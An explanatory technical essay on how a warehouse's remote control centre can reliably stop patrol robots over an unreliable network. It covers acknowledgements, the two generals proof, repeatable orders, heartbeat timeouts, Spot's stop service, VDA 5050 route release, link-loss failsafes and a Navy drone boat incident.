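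If two people have to approve each robot's restart, a forged stop takes longer to undo during a break-in. The company can reduce the harm by having the stop order halt only the robot's movement and leave its cameras and alarms running. On Spot, a program can read camera images without holding the lease. The guards would lose the patrol but keep six fixed views of the site.

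## What an acknowledgement proves and what it cannot

Suppose robot 4 receives the stop order and accepts it. The supervisor needs an acknowledgement before he tells the guard to go in, but the acknowledgement travels over the same network as the order and can be lost just as easily. The control centre could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but that message could be lost too. Computer scientists proved in the 1970s that no number of these replies can make both sides certain that they agree.

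### Two generals and a messenger

Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, presented the problem as a story about two generals, which Halpern and Moses (1990) retell in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Two divisions of an army camp on hilltops above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured. On this night, he gets through every time.

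General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A cannot know that, so he will not attack yet. General B sends the messenger back with a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B has the message, but B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. If A confirms the confirmation, he again cannot tell whether his last message got through.

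A cleverer plan would not help either, as this proof shows:

1. Suppose some plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and that it sometimes leads to an attack. Of all the nights that end in an attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages. Call that number *n*.
2. *n* is at least 1, because without any message B would not know about the attack.
3. Suppose A sent the last message that arrived. He receives nothing after sending it, so he attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
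4. Now suppose the enemy captures the messenger carrying that message, and any messenger who sets out later. A sees exactly what he saw before, so he still attacks.
5. The plan guarantees that nobody attacks alone, so B must attack as well.
6. Both generals have now attacked after only *n* − 1 delivered messages. But *n* was the smallest number that could lead to an attack, so the plan cannot exist.

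The same argument applies if B sent the last message. *Common knowledge revisited* states the result as a theorem that under any correct plan, neither general ever attacks. This holds even if the messenger always gets through, because each general has to allow for the possibility that he didn't.

### Knowing that the other side knows

Halpern and Moses use the idea of common knowledge to explain the generals' difficulty. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Their definition of knowledge also covers machines. A computer knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that fits what the computer has observed.

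A puzzle about muddy children shows the difference between shared and common knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead, so both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks them both whether they can prove that they are muddy, and they keep answering no. But if he first announces to them together that at least one child is muddy, they answer no once and then yes. Alice reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time. Both children already knew what their father announced, but Alice learned from the announcement that Bob knew it too. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

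Each message delivered over a network adds at most one level of knowledge. When the stop order arrives, the control centre does not know that robot 4 has it. When the acknowledgement arrives, the control centre knows, but the robot has no evidence that the centre knows. Another reply adds one more level, but common knowledge requires infinitely many. Halpern and Moses prove that the generals in the coordinated attack problem can attack only if their attack is common knowledge.

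Storing the stop order until the robot reconnects does not make its arrival common knowledge. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* sets out a theorem that if a network has no upper limit on how long a message can take, it can never become common knowledge that a message has arrived.

### Why the guard can still be safe

The proof shows that two parties cannot be certain of acting together when any message between them may fail to arrive, but it allows for a high probability that they will. The generals could improve their chances by sending a hundred messengers, although, as the lift example showed, repeated attempts help much less when they fail together. Halpern and Moses also describe weaker kinds of coordination that real systems can achieve, such as acting within a fixed time of each other. That would require a network that guarantees delivery within a known time, which the warehouse's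 Wi-Fi does not do.

The guard does not need this kind of agreement. If Robot 4 stops without anyone knowing, it only leaves an aisle without a patrol, whereas a general who attacks alone loses the battle. The robot can therefore stop as soon as it receives the order, without checking whether anyone knows it has. The guard waits for a report that the robot is standing still.

| What the network does | Robot 4 | Guard |
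|---|---|---|
| Loses the order | Continues its patrol | Stays out |
| Delivers the order but loses the report | Stands still | Stays out longer than necessary |
| Delivers both | Stands still | Goes in |

The guard never shares the aisle with a moving robot, even though the supervisor can't tell the first two cases apart. This depends on the report being true and on robot 4 staying still until someone releases it. The release must follow the opposite sequence, with the guard reporting that she has left before the supervisor sends it. If her radio call does not get through, robot 4 stands idle for longer. If a robot's permission to move expires unless the control centre renews it, the robot can stop without receiving an order.

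### Four sources of acknowledgement

An acknowledgement shows that the robot has stopped only if it comes from a part of the system that can detect whether the robot has stopped. At least four parts could send an acknowledgement, and a control screen could show one from any of them as a tick beside robot 4.

| Source | What it shows | Why robot 4 may still be moving |
|---|---|---|
| Message broker | The broker has the order. | The robot may be out of range or not subscribed. |
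| Robot's radio | The order reached the robot's network hardware. | The command program may have crashed before reading it. |
| Command software | The order passed its checks, and the software will try to carry it out. | The robot may still be braking, or the motors may not respond. |
| Motion sensors | The robot measured a speed of zero at a certain time. | It may have moved since, or a sensor may be faulty. |

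Suppose the supervisor clicks "stop" at 22:14:00. The broker acknowledges the order within a tenth of a second, and the screen changes to "delivered". The order reaches robot 4's radio, but the robot's command program has frozen, and a separate program keeps driving it along its planned route. By 22:14:20 robot 4 has travelled another 30 metres. The broker and the radio both worked correctly, and "delivered" was true in that the order reached both of them.

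*End-To-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes the same problem on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network returned an acknowledgement to the sender each time it delivered a message to a computer. This was never very helpful to the programs using the network, because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. Only the program responsible for the action can report whether it was done.

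Checking each leg of the journey separately does not replace that report. Saltzer and colleagues describe several local networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked messages for damage on every hop between them. Programmers assumed that this made the whole journey reliable. But one of the computers linking the networks swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and it did so while holding the data between hops, when no check applied. The errors damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to correct their files by hand from old printouts.

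Even a speed reading can mislead if it comes from the wrong message. MAVLink has separate messages for a vehicle's estimated position and speed and for the position and speed the autopilot is aiming for. If a developer connects the control screen to the target speed, the screen may show zero as soon as robot 4 accepts the stop, while it is still rolling. The estimated speed is better evidence, but if it comes from sensors that count wheel turns, it could also be zero while the robot slides down a wet ramp.

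### How MAVLink handles a command

Suppose the six robots use MAVLink. The control centre would then send a stop order in this way, according to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*:

1. It sends a message with the robot's address, a number for the type of command, up to seven settings and a counter at 0. It then starts a timer.
2. The robot checks the command and quickly returns an acknowledgement with the command's number and a result.
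3. If the timer runs out first, the control centre sends the command again with the counter at 1, and so on.
4. After a set number of attempts, which depends on the system, the control centre gives up.

MAVLink's documentation describes this as guaranteed delivery, but the sender gives up after a set number of attempts. With five attempts and a one-second timer, the control centre would stop trying after five seconds, by which time robot 4 could have travelled 7.5 metres. The lack of an answer would not show whether the robot had received the order.

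An unofficial handbook by AeroCoder lists seven possible results. For a stop order, they could mean the following:

| Result | What it tells the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 0, accepted | The order is valid and the robot will try to stop. |
| 1, temporarily rejected | The robot is busy, perhaps because it is already stopping. |
| 2, denied | Sending the same order again is unlikely to help. |
| 3, unsupported | The robot has no such command. |
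| 4, failed | The robot could not carry out the order. |
| 5, in progress | The robot has started to stop. |
| 6, cancelled | Someone has cancelled the stop. |

For most commands, "accepted" means that the robot will try to act, and no later message reports that it has finished. For a command that takes longer, the robot can first return "in progress", sometimes with a percentage, and return "accepted" only when the command is complete. Robot 4 could therefore return "accepted" before it brakes or after it has stopped, depending on how its developers programmed the stop command. The control centre's developers need to know which method the robot uses.

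A "Temporarily rejected" reply can also mislead. If robot 4 treats stopping as a long-running command and the control centre sends a second copy, the robot should reject the copy because it is still carrying out the first. A supervisor who sees only the rejection may think the robot has refused to stop.

MAVLink also has a message that cancels a long command, such as a patrol. A robot that does not support cancellation may continue and send progress reports until it finishes. MAVLink marks the cancel message as unfinished and warns against using it in stable systems, so a separate stop command is the safer choice.

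### Matching the answer to the order

A MAVLink acknowledgement identifies the type of command but not the individual order. In *Question about handling command ACK ambiguity*, David (2025) asked other developers what happens when an operator sends two mode changes in quick succession and receives only one acknowledgement. The operator cannot tell which change the vehicle accepted. Another developer, Steven Owens, found the same problem with arming (making a vehicle's motors ready) and disarming (turning them off), because both are settings of one command and the acknowledgement doesn't include the setting.

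Suppose "resume" and "stop" were two settings of one command. The supervisor sends robot 4 a "resume". A second later the guard calls, and the supervisor sends a "stop". The network delivers the "resume" but loses the "stop". The robot acknowledges the "resume", and the control centre could mistake this for an acknowledgement of the "stop".

Hamish Willee, who answered David, confirmed that MAVLink has no reliable way to tell such commands apart. He said a vehicle should handle one command of each type at a time and temporarily reject any other, and the control station should wait for the acknowledgement, which usually takes about a second. That works for changes of mode, but a stop order should not have to wait behind an unanswered "resume". Giving "stop" its own command number would avoid both the wait and the confusion.

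The counter in the command shows that a message is a repeat but does not identify the original, as a developer noted in *What's the sense of confirmation field in COMMAND_LONG*. A better acknowledgement would include the order's unique number, so the control centre could match "order 42, stopped" to the order it sent.

### Orders that are safe to repeat

The control centre cannot tell a lost order from a lost acknowledgement, so it has to resend after either. Robot 4 may therefore receive the same stop order more than once. A command is idempotent if carrying it out again has no further effect, and Willee says MAVLink commands are designed to be idempotent.

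A stopped robot that receives "be stopped" again stays stopped, but a command that switches between moving and stopped would restart it. This would happen if the first copy stopped robot 4, its acknowledgement was lost, and the sender repeated the command. A system that counts stops could fail in a less dangerous way, by treating the two copies as separate stops and waiting for two releases before letting the robot move.

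The network cannot solve this by removing duplicates because, as Saltzer and colleagues point out, the network treats a program's repeated request as a different message. The receiving program has to recognise the repeat. If robot 4 recognises a second copy of order 42, it should stay still and acknowledge the order again, since the first acknowledgement may never have arrived. It should also report that it has stopped, because an error message such as "nothing to cancel" would suggest that the order had failed.

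### The "resume" that arrives late

Repeating a stop order is harmless, but a late "resume" order can undo a stop. Suppose the supervisor sends robot 4 order 41, a resume, at 22:20:00, and the message gets stuck in a queue. At 22:20:05 a guard asks to enter the robot's aisle. The supervisor sends order 42, a stop, over a second connection. Robot 4 receives it and confirms that it is standing still, and the guard goes in. At 22:20:20 order 41 finally arrives. If robot 4 doesn't check the order's age, it starts driving while the guard is in the aisle.

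If the robot stores the highest order number it has accepted, it can reject order 41 after accepting order 42. This works only if a repeated order keeps its original number. If the control centre resent the old "resume" as order 43, the robot would treat it as a new order. The control centre should also stop resending any unanswered "resume" as soon as it issues a stop.

Robot 4 has to keep the number through a restart, and every person or program that can command it has to use the same series of numbers. If the dispatch program is at order 900 and the supervisor's console is at order 42, the robot could reject the supervisor's stop as old. Numbers that the network adds for each connection are not enough, because messages sent over separate connections can arrive out of order, as Saltzer and colleagues explain. MAVLink's signature timestamps have the same weakness, since the vehicle compares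 them with earlier messages on the same link. Willee says a vehicle may reject commands with older sequence numbers, partly to catch old messages from another channel, but this is optional.

A release command could also include the number of the stop it ends. Robot 4 would then move only after receiving "release stop 42", so an old "resume" sent before that stop could not restart the robot.

### When the robot stops and the report is lost

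Suppose robot 4 receives order 42, stops, and sends an acknowledgement that never arrives. The robot should remain stopped and keep reporting its state. It does not need confirmation that the supervisor has received a report, and it should not resume just because nobody has answered.

The supervisor's first step is to send order 42 again, which is safe because the order is repeatable. If a new report shows that robot 4 is standing still, the problem is over. If no report arrives, he should treat the robot as moving when he decides whether the guard may enter.

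Suppose orders and acknowledgements each have a 2% chance of being lost, independently of one another. When no acknowledgement arrives, there is about a 49% chance that robot 4 received the order and a 51% chance that it did not. If five attempts go unanswered, there is a 97% chance that at least one order arrived. But that figure assumes independent losses, and robot 4 may be in the lift, which could block all five attempts.

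When the supervisor decides whether the aisle still has a patrol, he should assume that robot 4 has stopped, because it may well have. If he needs the aisle watched, he should send another robot or a guard who knows that robot 4 may be moving.

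## Permission that expires when contact is lost

After five unanswered stop orders, the supervisor has to assume robot 4 is still moving, however long he waits, because its basic rule is to keep driving until a message stops it. The company can reverse that rule by having the control centre send robot 4 a short message every half second that allows it to keep moving. The robot stops by itself when these messages no longer arrive.

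An expiring permission is authority to act that ends after a set time or distance unless someone renews it. A robot that loses contact therefore stops when its permission runs out, instead of continuing its patrol. The supervisor can also stop robot 4 when none of his orders get through, because the control centre only has to stop sending renewals. The idea is well established, and EU rules already require remote-controlled machines to stop if a validation signal does not arrive in time.

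### Heartbeat, timer and stop

The messages that renew the permission are heartbeats, which the control centre now sends to the robot. The robot can then check the link itself and stop without waiting for anyone. For robot 4, the procedure could be:

1. Every 0.5 seconds, the control centre sends a heartbeat with a new number.
2. The robot checks that the heartbeat is genuine and newer than the last one. If so, it sets a timer back to zero. If not, the timer keeps running.
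3. Many times a second, the robot compares the timer with its timeout, which is 3 seconds in this example.
4. If the timer passes 3 seconds, the robot brakes.
5. The robot then stands still until someone releases it, even if the heartbeats return.

Without the last step, the timer could make matters worse. Suppose the supervisor's stop order is lost in a ten-second outage. Robot 4 stops after three seconds, and a guard sees that it has stopped and walks into the aisle. If the robot started again as soon as the heartbeats returned, it would resume a patrol that the supervisor thinks he has ended.

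The timer must also keep running when other software on the robot fails. If the timer is part of a command program that freezes, it freezes too, and a separate program may keep driving the robot.

Even a timer that works correctly won't stop Robot 4 if the network loses the stop order but still delivers the heartbeats. The robot's link works and its permission is still valid, so it continues its patrol. The control centre can prevent this by ending the heartbeats as soon as the supervisor presses "stop". Or it can include the stop order in every later heartbeat. Robot 4 then stops when it receives one of these heartbeats, or when the timer runs out because none arrived.

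### Five metres after the last heartbeat

Suppose robot 4 receives one valid heartbeat and then nothing more. It drives at full speed until the timer runs out, takes 0.2 seconds to react and needs half a metre to brake. The farthest it can travel is:

distance = speed × (timeout + reaction time) + braking distance

= 1.5 × (3 + 0.2) + 0.5 = 5.3 metres

If the robot brakes evenly, braking takes about 0.7 seconds, so it comes to a stop 3.9 seconds after the last heartbeat. This holds whether or not a report gets back to the control centre. The control centre and the robot do not need to agree on the time of day, because each only has to measure a few seconds correctly.

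The 5.3 metres start when robot 4 receives its last heartbeat, which may be later than the control centre expects. If that heartbeat waits in a queue for two seconds, the robot drives for two seconds longer and covers another three metres. The robot can't detect the delay from the heartbeat's number, because the delayed heartbeat is still the newest one it has received.

Suppose the supervisor presses "stop" at 22:14:00, the control centre ends the heartbeats, and no report comes back. If the network never delays a heartbeat by more than two seconds, and the timer and brakes work, robot 4 will be standing still by 22:14:06. The supervisor could then let the guard in. He cannot check the timer or brakes from his desk, so a report of zero speed would still be better evidence. But he now has a time after which the aisle should be safe, which he could not get by repeating an unanswered stop order.

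### The cost in needless stops

A robot that stops when it hears nothing will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong. With a heartbeat every 0.5 seconds and a 3-second timeout, the network has to lose six in a row. (The sixth is due just as the timer runs out, so in practice a developer would set the timeout slightly above 3 seconds.)

The control centre sends robot 4 172,800 heartbeats a day. If the network loses 20% of them independently, the chance of losing six particular heartbeats in a row is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. Each run must also follow a heartbeat that arrived, which has a probability of 0.8. The expected number of needless stops is therefore 172,800 × 0.8 × 0.000064, or about nine a day. At 2% loss, the same calculation gives about one needless stop every 250 years.

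A shorter timeout reduces the distance but quickly increases the number of stops. These figures assume that the robot works around the clock and that someone releases it immediately each time:

| Timeout | Farthest travel after the last heartbeat | Needless stops at 2% loss | Needless stops at 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.3 metres | 68 a day | About 5,500 a day |
| 2 seconds | 3.8 metres | One in 37 days | About 220 a day |
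| 3 seconds | 5.3 metres | One in 250 years | About 9 a day |
| 5 seconds | 8.3 metres | Practically none | One in 71 days |

The company can also send heartbeats more often. At four a second, a 3-second timer would run out only if the network lost twelve in a row. Even if the network lost 20% of heartbeats, that would happen only about once in two and a half years. Robot 4 would still stop within 5.3 metres.

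All of this holds only if heartbeats are lost independently of one another. With the earlier pattern of 40-second lift rides, robot 4 also has an average loss of 2%. The table gives one needless stop in 250 years for that loss rate, but robot 4 would stop on every ride, about 43 times a day, however often the control centre sent heartbeats.

Any outage longer than 3 seconds stops the robot, and an outage of 2.5 to 3 seconds stops it if six heartbeats fall within that time. An ordinary half-second handover between access points is harmless because the robot misses only one or two heartbeats. The portable stop switch that Beuster and colleagues tested needed up to 5.9 seconds to reconnect on a weak signal, and a robot with a similar radio would stop during a reconnection that long. In some places that is only a nuisance, but a robot that halts in a doorway or on a ramp can be a danger.

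### How Spot checks for a live program

Spot, the four-legged robot, has a software stop based on this principle. The robot is close to the warehouse example, since an update described in Rocking Robots' *Boston Dynamics updates Spot for industrial facility inspection* lets it make scheduled security patrols without direct oversight. Boston Dynamics uses the term "endpoints" for the programs that must check in with the robot. A company sets them up in three stages:

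1. **Configuration.** A program sends the robot a list of the endpoints it should expect, with a role and a timeout for each.
2. **Registration.** Each endpoint registers for its role.
3. **Check-in.** Each endpoint regularly sends the robot a message that contains a stop level and the answer to a challenge.

The challenge is a number that the robot sends in its reply to the previous check-in. Spot's challenges have 64 binary digits. The endpoint has to return the number with each 1 changed to 0 and each 0 changed to 1. If the answer is wrong, the robot does not reset the timer. The first check-in always fails this test because the endpoint has not yet received a challenge, and developers can ignore that error.

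A correct answer shows that the endpoint was running after the robot issued the challenge, because a recording of yesterday's check-in would contain the answer to a different number. The answer does not prove who sent it, since anyone can reverse digits.

The challenge also limits how long a check-in can be delayed and still count. With a 3-second timeout, the robot stops if nobody answers a challenge within 3 seconds. In the worst case, an endpoint answers at once, its message waits in a queue for almost 3 seconds, and the robot then resets the timer for another 3. If robot 4 used this method, it could drive for about 6 seconds after the control centre sent its last check-in. With the reaction time and braking distance from before, that comes to 9.8 metres. This limit is almost twice the earlier figure, but it holds however long the network delays messages.

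An endpoint can choose between three stop levels:

| Stop level | What Spot does |
|---|---|
| None | Allows the motors to have power, but does not switch them on. |
| Settle then cut | Tries to stop and sit down, then cuts motor power. |
| Cut | Cuts motor power immediately. |

Spot applies the strictest level that any endpoint requests. If an endpoint misses its timeout, Spot first tries to settle. According to a protocol file from Boston Dynamics (2022), it then cuts the power, typically 3 to 4 seconds later, unless the company has set a different time. A warehouse that uses Spot should add this delay to the guard's waiting time.

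A timeout can therefore be gentler than an on-screen stop button. In Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint*, an example program for developers, the red "STOP" button cuts power immediately. The company operating the robot could connect its supervisor's button to "settle then cut" instead.

The client code published by Boston Dynamics (2023) also handles the loss of a single stop order. When someone presses "stop", the program changes the stop level in all its later check-ins, so if the network loses the first one, the next one repeats the order. If none gets through, the timer runs out. When contact returns, the check-ins still carry the stop order.

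By default, this code checks in three times per timeout, so three failures in a row would stop the robot. With a 3-second timeout and 2% of check-ins failing independently, the robot would stop this way about twice every three days. A developer can shorten the check-in interval without lengthening the timeout.

Once a stop is over and every endpoint sends "none" again, Spot's motors stay off until a program switches them on. A company can require a person's approval for that step, but the motors staying off is no protection if an automatic dispatch program sends the power command as soon as the robot will accept it.

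### Timeouts of up to 18 hours

The robot's firmware, which runs below the level of ordinary programs, checks the communications of one main endpoint. Boston Dynamics limits that endpoint's timeout to 65,530 seconds, or a little over 18 hours. At robot 4's speed, that is enough time to travel 98 kilometres, although its battery would run out long before. Boston Dynamics does not present this maximum as a recommendation, but the robot would accept it, and the timer would then be practically useless.

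Companies can also leave the timer out. Up to version 3.2 of its software, Spot would not power its motors until someone had set up the stop service. Since version 3.3, the robot can operate without it.

Boston Dynamics now has a broader service for lost contact, described in its *Keepalive Service*. A program gives the robot a policy, which lists actions to take after different periods without a check-in. In the company's example, the robot records the event after 10 seconds, begins an automatic return after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. According to the company's *Spot Release Notes*, the service left its trial phase in version 4.1.0, and the robot's handheld tablet uses it.

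The stages suit an inspection robot that may walk out of range and back, but they would be too slow for robot 4. It would drive for 15 seconds, or more than 22 metres, before the lost contact changed its movement, and it could then keep moving for another ten seconds on its way back.

Spot can operate without any policy. When an endpoint registers for the software stop, the robot automatically creates a policy with the same timeout, but a program can remove it. A policy can also disappear when control of the robot is transferred. If the supervisor's console ties its policy to its own lease, the robot deletes that policy when it issues the next lease, perhaps to a dispatch program. The company would have to make sure that the dispatch program creates its own policy.

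Boston Dynamics also encourages developers to send short-lived movement commands and keep repeating them, so that the robot stops if their program fails. Each command acts as a permission that soon expires. This works for a program that steers the robot step by step, but not for a patrol that the robot stores and runs by itself.

### A permission measured in metres

VDA 5050, the specification for transport robots, limits a robot's permission mainly by distance. Version 3.0.0, which appeared in March 2026, is the current release, according to *What is the VDA 5050?* by IFL, the institute that leads the specification's technical development. Shinde notes in *VDA 5050 Tutorial*, a software vendor's guide, that most vehicles in factories still use version 2.

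Under the specification, the control centre divides a robot's route into a part it has released and a part it has only planned. The robot may drive to the end of the released part, which VDA calls the decision point, and has to stop there unless the control centre has released more. A robot that loses its connection does the same.

VDA forbids the control centre from taking back a released stretch of route by sending a new version, because the message might not arrive. The control centre must assume that the robot has already driven the whole released route. It can stop the robot sooner only by sending a pause or a cancellation, and the network can lose either message.

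If a cancellation is lost, robot 4 can therefore drive no farther than the end of its released route. It can go farthest when the message is lost just after the control centre has extended that route. If the centre adds a stretch each time the robot has a certain distance left, the maximum is that remaining distance plus the added stretch.

The remaining distance cannot be zero, or the robot would brake at every decision point. To keep moving through a 3-second gap in the connection, robot 4 needs 4.5 metres to drive and half a metre to brake, so the control centre should extend the route when 5 metres are left. The result then depends on the length of each stretch:

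| Route released at a time | Farthest travel after a lost cancellation | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 10 metres | 7 seconds |
| 30 metres | 35 metres | 23 seconds |
| A whole 600-metre patrol | 600 metres | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

VDA allows all three. Releasing short stretches takes more messages and more points on the map, so a developer who wants smooth patrols and little network traffic has a reason to release the whole route. This also determines how far the robot can travel after a failed stop, which the developer may not realise.

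The limit also works when the network loses only the cancellation message, because VDA does not let the control centre extend an order it has cancelled. A lost pause is worse because the order remains active. If the control centre keeps releasing new stretches, robot 4 can finish its entire patrol while the supervisor believes it has paused.

A limit on how far the robot may travel protects the guard differently from a limit on how long it may travel. Suppose robot 4 has 35 metres of released route when the cancellation fails, and a pallet blocks its way. If someone moves the pallet ten minutes later, the robot will drive on, because its permission has not expired. The supervisor therefore can't make the aisle safe by waiting 23 seconds, but he can tell the guard that the robot should not go beyond the decision point. With a 3-second timer, he could tell her when the robot should have stopped,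 but only roughly where.

A robot that plans its own path may detour through another aisle if something blocks the direct route, so it can travel more than 35 metres and end up somewhere the supervisor did not expect.

### Zones with an expiry time

Version 3.0.0 also includes time-limited permission. The control centre can mark an area as a release zone, and a robot must request access before it enters. The control centre can grant access until a stated time and extend it by sending a later time. If the permission expires while the robot is inside, the robot stops, leaves or continues, depending on what the company has chosen for that zone. If the company hasn't chosen, the robot stops and reports an error.

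A company could turn the guard's aisle into such a zone and renew robot 4's access every few seconds. If the zone is set to "stop" and the renewals end with 10 seconds of permission left, the robot would travel at most another 15.8 metres. If the zone is set to "continue", the expiry has no effect on a robot already inside.

The control centre can also revoke access early, but VDA requires it to treat the permission as still valid until the robot confirms the change.

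Unlike a heartbeat timer, an expiry time works only if the robot's clock agrees with the control centre's. If robot 4's clock is two minutes slow, the robot may stay in the aisle for two minutes after its permission has expired by the control centre's clock. The specification also makes support for zones optional, so some compliant robots can't use them.

VDA 5050 includes a heartbeat between the robot and the broker. When it fails, the broker notifies the control centre that the connection has broken, but the robot is still free to finish its released route. If the control centre's software crashes while the broker keeps running, the heartbeat doesn't fail.

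Even the notification can be slow. Shinde recommends a 15-second heartbeat, because at 60 seconds a vehicle that has lost contact can still appear connected for up to a minute and a half. Robot 4 could travel 135 metres in that time. Under MQTT, each program sets this interval for its own connection, so the company has to check the setting both on the robot and in the control centre.

### A heartbeat from behind a frozen screen

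A heartbeat proves only that the program sending it is running and can reach the robot. Suppose the supervisor's screen freezes at 22:14 and clicking "stop" does nothing. Boston Dynamics' client code sends its check-ins from a separate background process within the program, which can continue after the screen freezes. That process still answers every challenge correctly, so robot 4 keeps its permission to move even though the supervisor, the only person who could stop it, has no working stop button.

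The code runs a test before each check-in and ends the check-ins if the test fails. By default, the test always passes. A developer could replace it with one that fails when the screen has not updated for a second, so that a frozen screen would stop the robot within a few seconds.

Heartbeats still don't show that anyone is watching the robots. The company could have the heartbeats stop unless the supervisor presses a button every few minutes. This would detect an absent supervisor, but one who presses the button forty times a night may soon do it without looking at the robots.

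The heartbeat can also fail to detect lost contact if it comes from the robot itself. DroneDeploy's sample settings for connecting its software to Spot assign the main endpoint to that software. If a company ran such a program on a computer mounted on the robot, the check-ins would never cross the radio link, and Robot 4 could lose all contact with the control centre without missing one. Registering the supervisor's console as a second endpoint would solve this, because Spot requires check-ins from both, but it would also add a second source of needless stops.

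### When staff lengthen or remove the timer

Every extra second of timeout adds 1.5 metres to the distance robot 4 can travel after losing contact. A supervisor tired of releasing it after every lift ride might ask for a 45-second timeout. That would end the 43 daily stops, but the robot could travel 68 metres after losing contact anywhere on the site. Applying the longer timeout only inside the lift, with the doors shut, would avoid this. The robot would need a reliable way to detect whether the doors are shut, and would have to return to the 3-second timeout before they opened.

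Staff may also switch the timer off. At 20% loss, the six robots would make about 53 needless stops a day. If the supervisor spends two minutes on each, looking through the cameras and releasing the robot, he spends an hour and three quarters a day on a safety measure that, as far as he can see, has never protected anyone. On Spot, removing the policy would end these stops, and the robot would patrol as well as before, so nobody would notice the lost protection until an outage coincided with a stop order.

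The company can make this less likely by treating frequent stops as a network fault. Recording where each one happens would show whether robot 4 needs another access point in a back corner, more frequent heartbeats on a crowded channel or a route that avoids the lift. The control centre can also read each robot's timer settings before a patrol and keep the robot in its dock if the timer is missing or longer than the site allows. Spot's software can report its endpoints and their timeouts, so this check could run automatically.

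## What the robot should do when the link is down

When robot 4's timer runs out, nobody can send the robot new instructions, so its developers have to program its response, called link-loss behaviour, in advance. So far the robot has simply braked, which is usually right when a guard is about to walk into the aisle. But if the robot is in a fire exit, braking leaves it blocking the way out. The developers should therefore aim for a safe state, the condition in which a given machine, in a given place, endangers people least.

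### Six ways to respond

| Behaviour | Where it is safe | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | An open aisle with people nearby | Doorways, escape routes and blind corners with forklift traffic |
| Finish a short segment, then stop | Routes with a suitable stopping place every few metres | Places where someone just ahead believes the robot has already stopped |
| Return to base | An empty site with a clear route home | A site where people are walking along that route |
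| Hold position | Slopes, water and air, where a machine without power would roll, drift or fall | Long outages, because holding uses the battery |
| Continue the task | Areas closed to people, where developers expect the link to fail | Anywhere that people rely on a stop order |
| Hand over to a person nearby | A site with trained guards who carry a local control | A site with nobody close, or with a stranger close |

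The robot can stop immediately, braking and then doing nothing until someone releases it, or it can hold position, using its motors to stay where it is.

Continuing the task is the worst choice for the guard, because a stop order that the network loses then has no effect. Returning to base is unsuitable if the company uses silence as a stop order, because the same signal can't mean both. The control centre can stop robot 4 by ending its heartbeats, but not if the robot responds to silence by driving home. From 200 metres away, the journey takes more than two minutes, and the robot may pass through the guard's aisle on the way.

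### Two sets of real settings

ArduPilot's *Failsafes* describes the choices in Rover, open-source autopilot software for ground vehicles. By default, Rover's timeout is 5 seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. The vehicle's response depends on two other settings:

| Setting | Option | What robot 4 would do on an automatic patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Link failsafe | Disabled | Continue |
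| | Enabled | Carry out the action chosen below |
| | Enabled, but continue automatic missions | Continue |
| Action | Nothing | Continue |
| | Return home | Drive home |
| | Hold | Stop and stay in place |
| | Retrace its path home | Drive home the way it came, or use one of the two previous actions if it can't |

Three of these options leave robot 4 on patrol. Even if a company sets the timeout carefully and switches the failsafe on, it has no protection if someone chose "nothing" as the action or told the robot to continue its missions.

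The failsafe also stays inactive, whatever the settings, if no ground station has ever connected. If a technician restarts robot 4 in a back corner without coverage and starts a stored patrol from a panel on the machine, the robot will have received no heartbeat since the restart, so it will not respond to the lack of one. Requiring at least one valid heartbeat before every patrol would prevent this.

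When the link returns, Rover does not resume its mission until someone changes its mode. However, a rover in "hold" ignores its other failsafes by default, including the one for a low battery. If robot 4 held position in a doorway during a long outage, it could stay there until its battery was flat, and someone would then have to drag it out.

Emesent's Hovermap is a laser-scanning device that can fly a drone along a planned route. If it loses its connection to the operator's app during a mission, it continues to the last waypoint the operator set. The failsafe starts only when it gets there, and the drone then returns home. This makes sense for a drone that maps places beyond radio range, because it couldn't do that work if it turned back as soon as it lost the connection.

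It would be a poor choice for robot 4. If the robot lost contact 100 metres into a 600-metre patrol, it would drive another 500 metres, for more than five and a half minutes, before turning back.

Hovermap's response also depends on the mode and on what else has failed. If a person is steering the drone by remote control in the assisted mode and that link fails, the drone starts to return home without waiting for a waypoint. Only one failsafe can run at a time, and Emesent ranks them. A low battery ranks above a lost connection to the app, and a critically low battery ranks above both and makes the drone land. To predict how a disconnected robot will move, a supervisor needs the whole ranking, because the fault that cut the link may have caused others.

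Another Hovermap failsafe shows a danger in driving home along the same path. If the device cannot plan a route, perhaps because of heavy dust, it retraces its path for up to 30 metres. While it does so, it can't detect new obstacles that move into its way. A guard could have entered Robot 4's path since the robot first drove along it. The robot should retrace its path only if its obstacle detection works throughout.

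### Drone boats that stopped by themselves

In May 2025, the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and military personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, citing the same report, gives the number that idled as more than a dozen.

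The boats used Lattice, control software from the defence company Anduril. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril replied that the failures reported in the press were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests and that the stories clearly came from its competitors. It acknowledged that people had to tow "several" idle boats ashore because of a software fault, but said that engineers fixed the fault before testing resumed, according to Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company also argued, fairly, that large exercises are the right place to discover such problems because they combine systems built on different assumptions.

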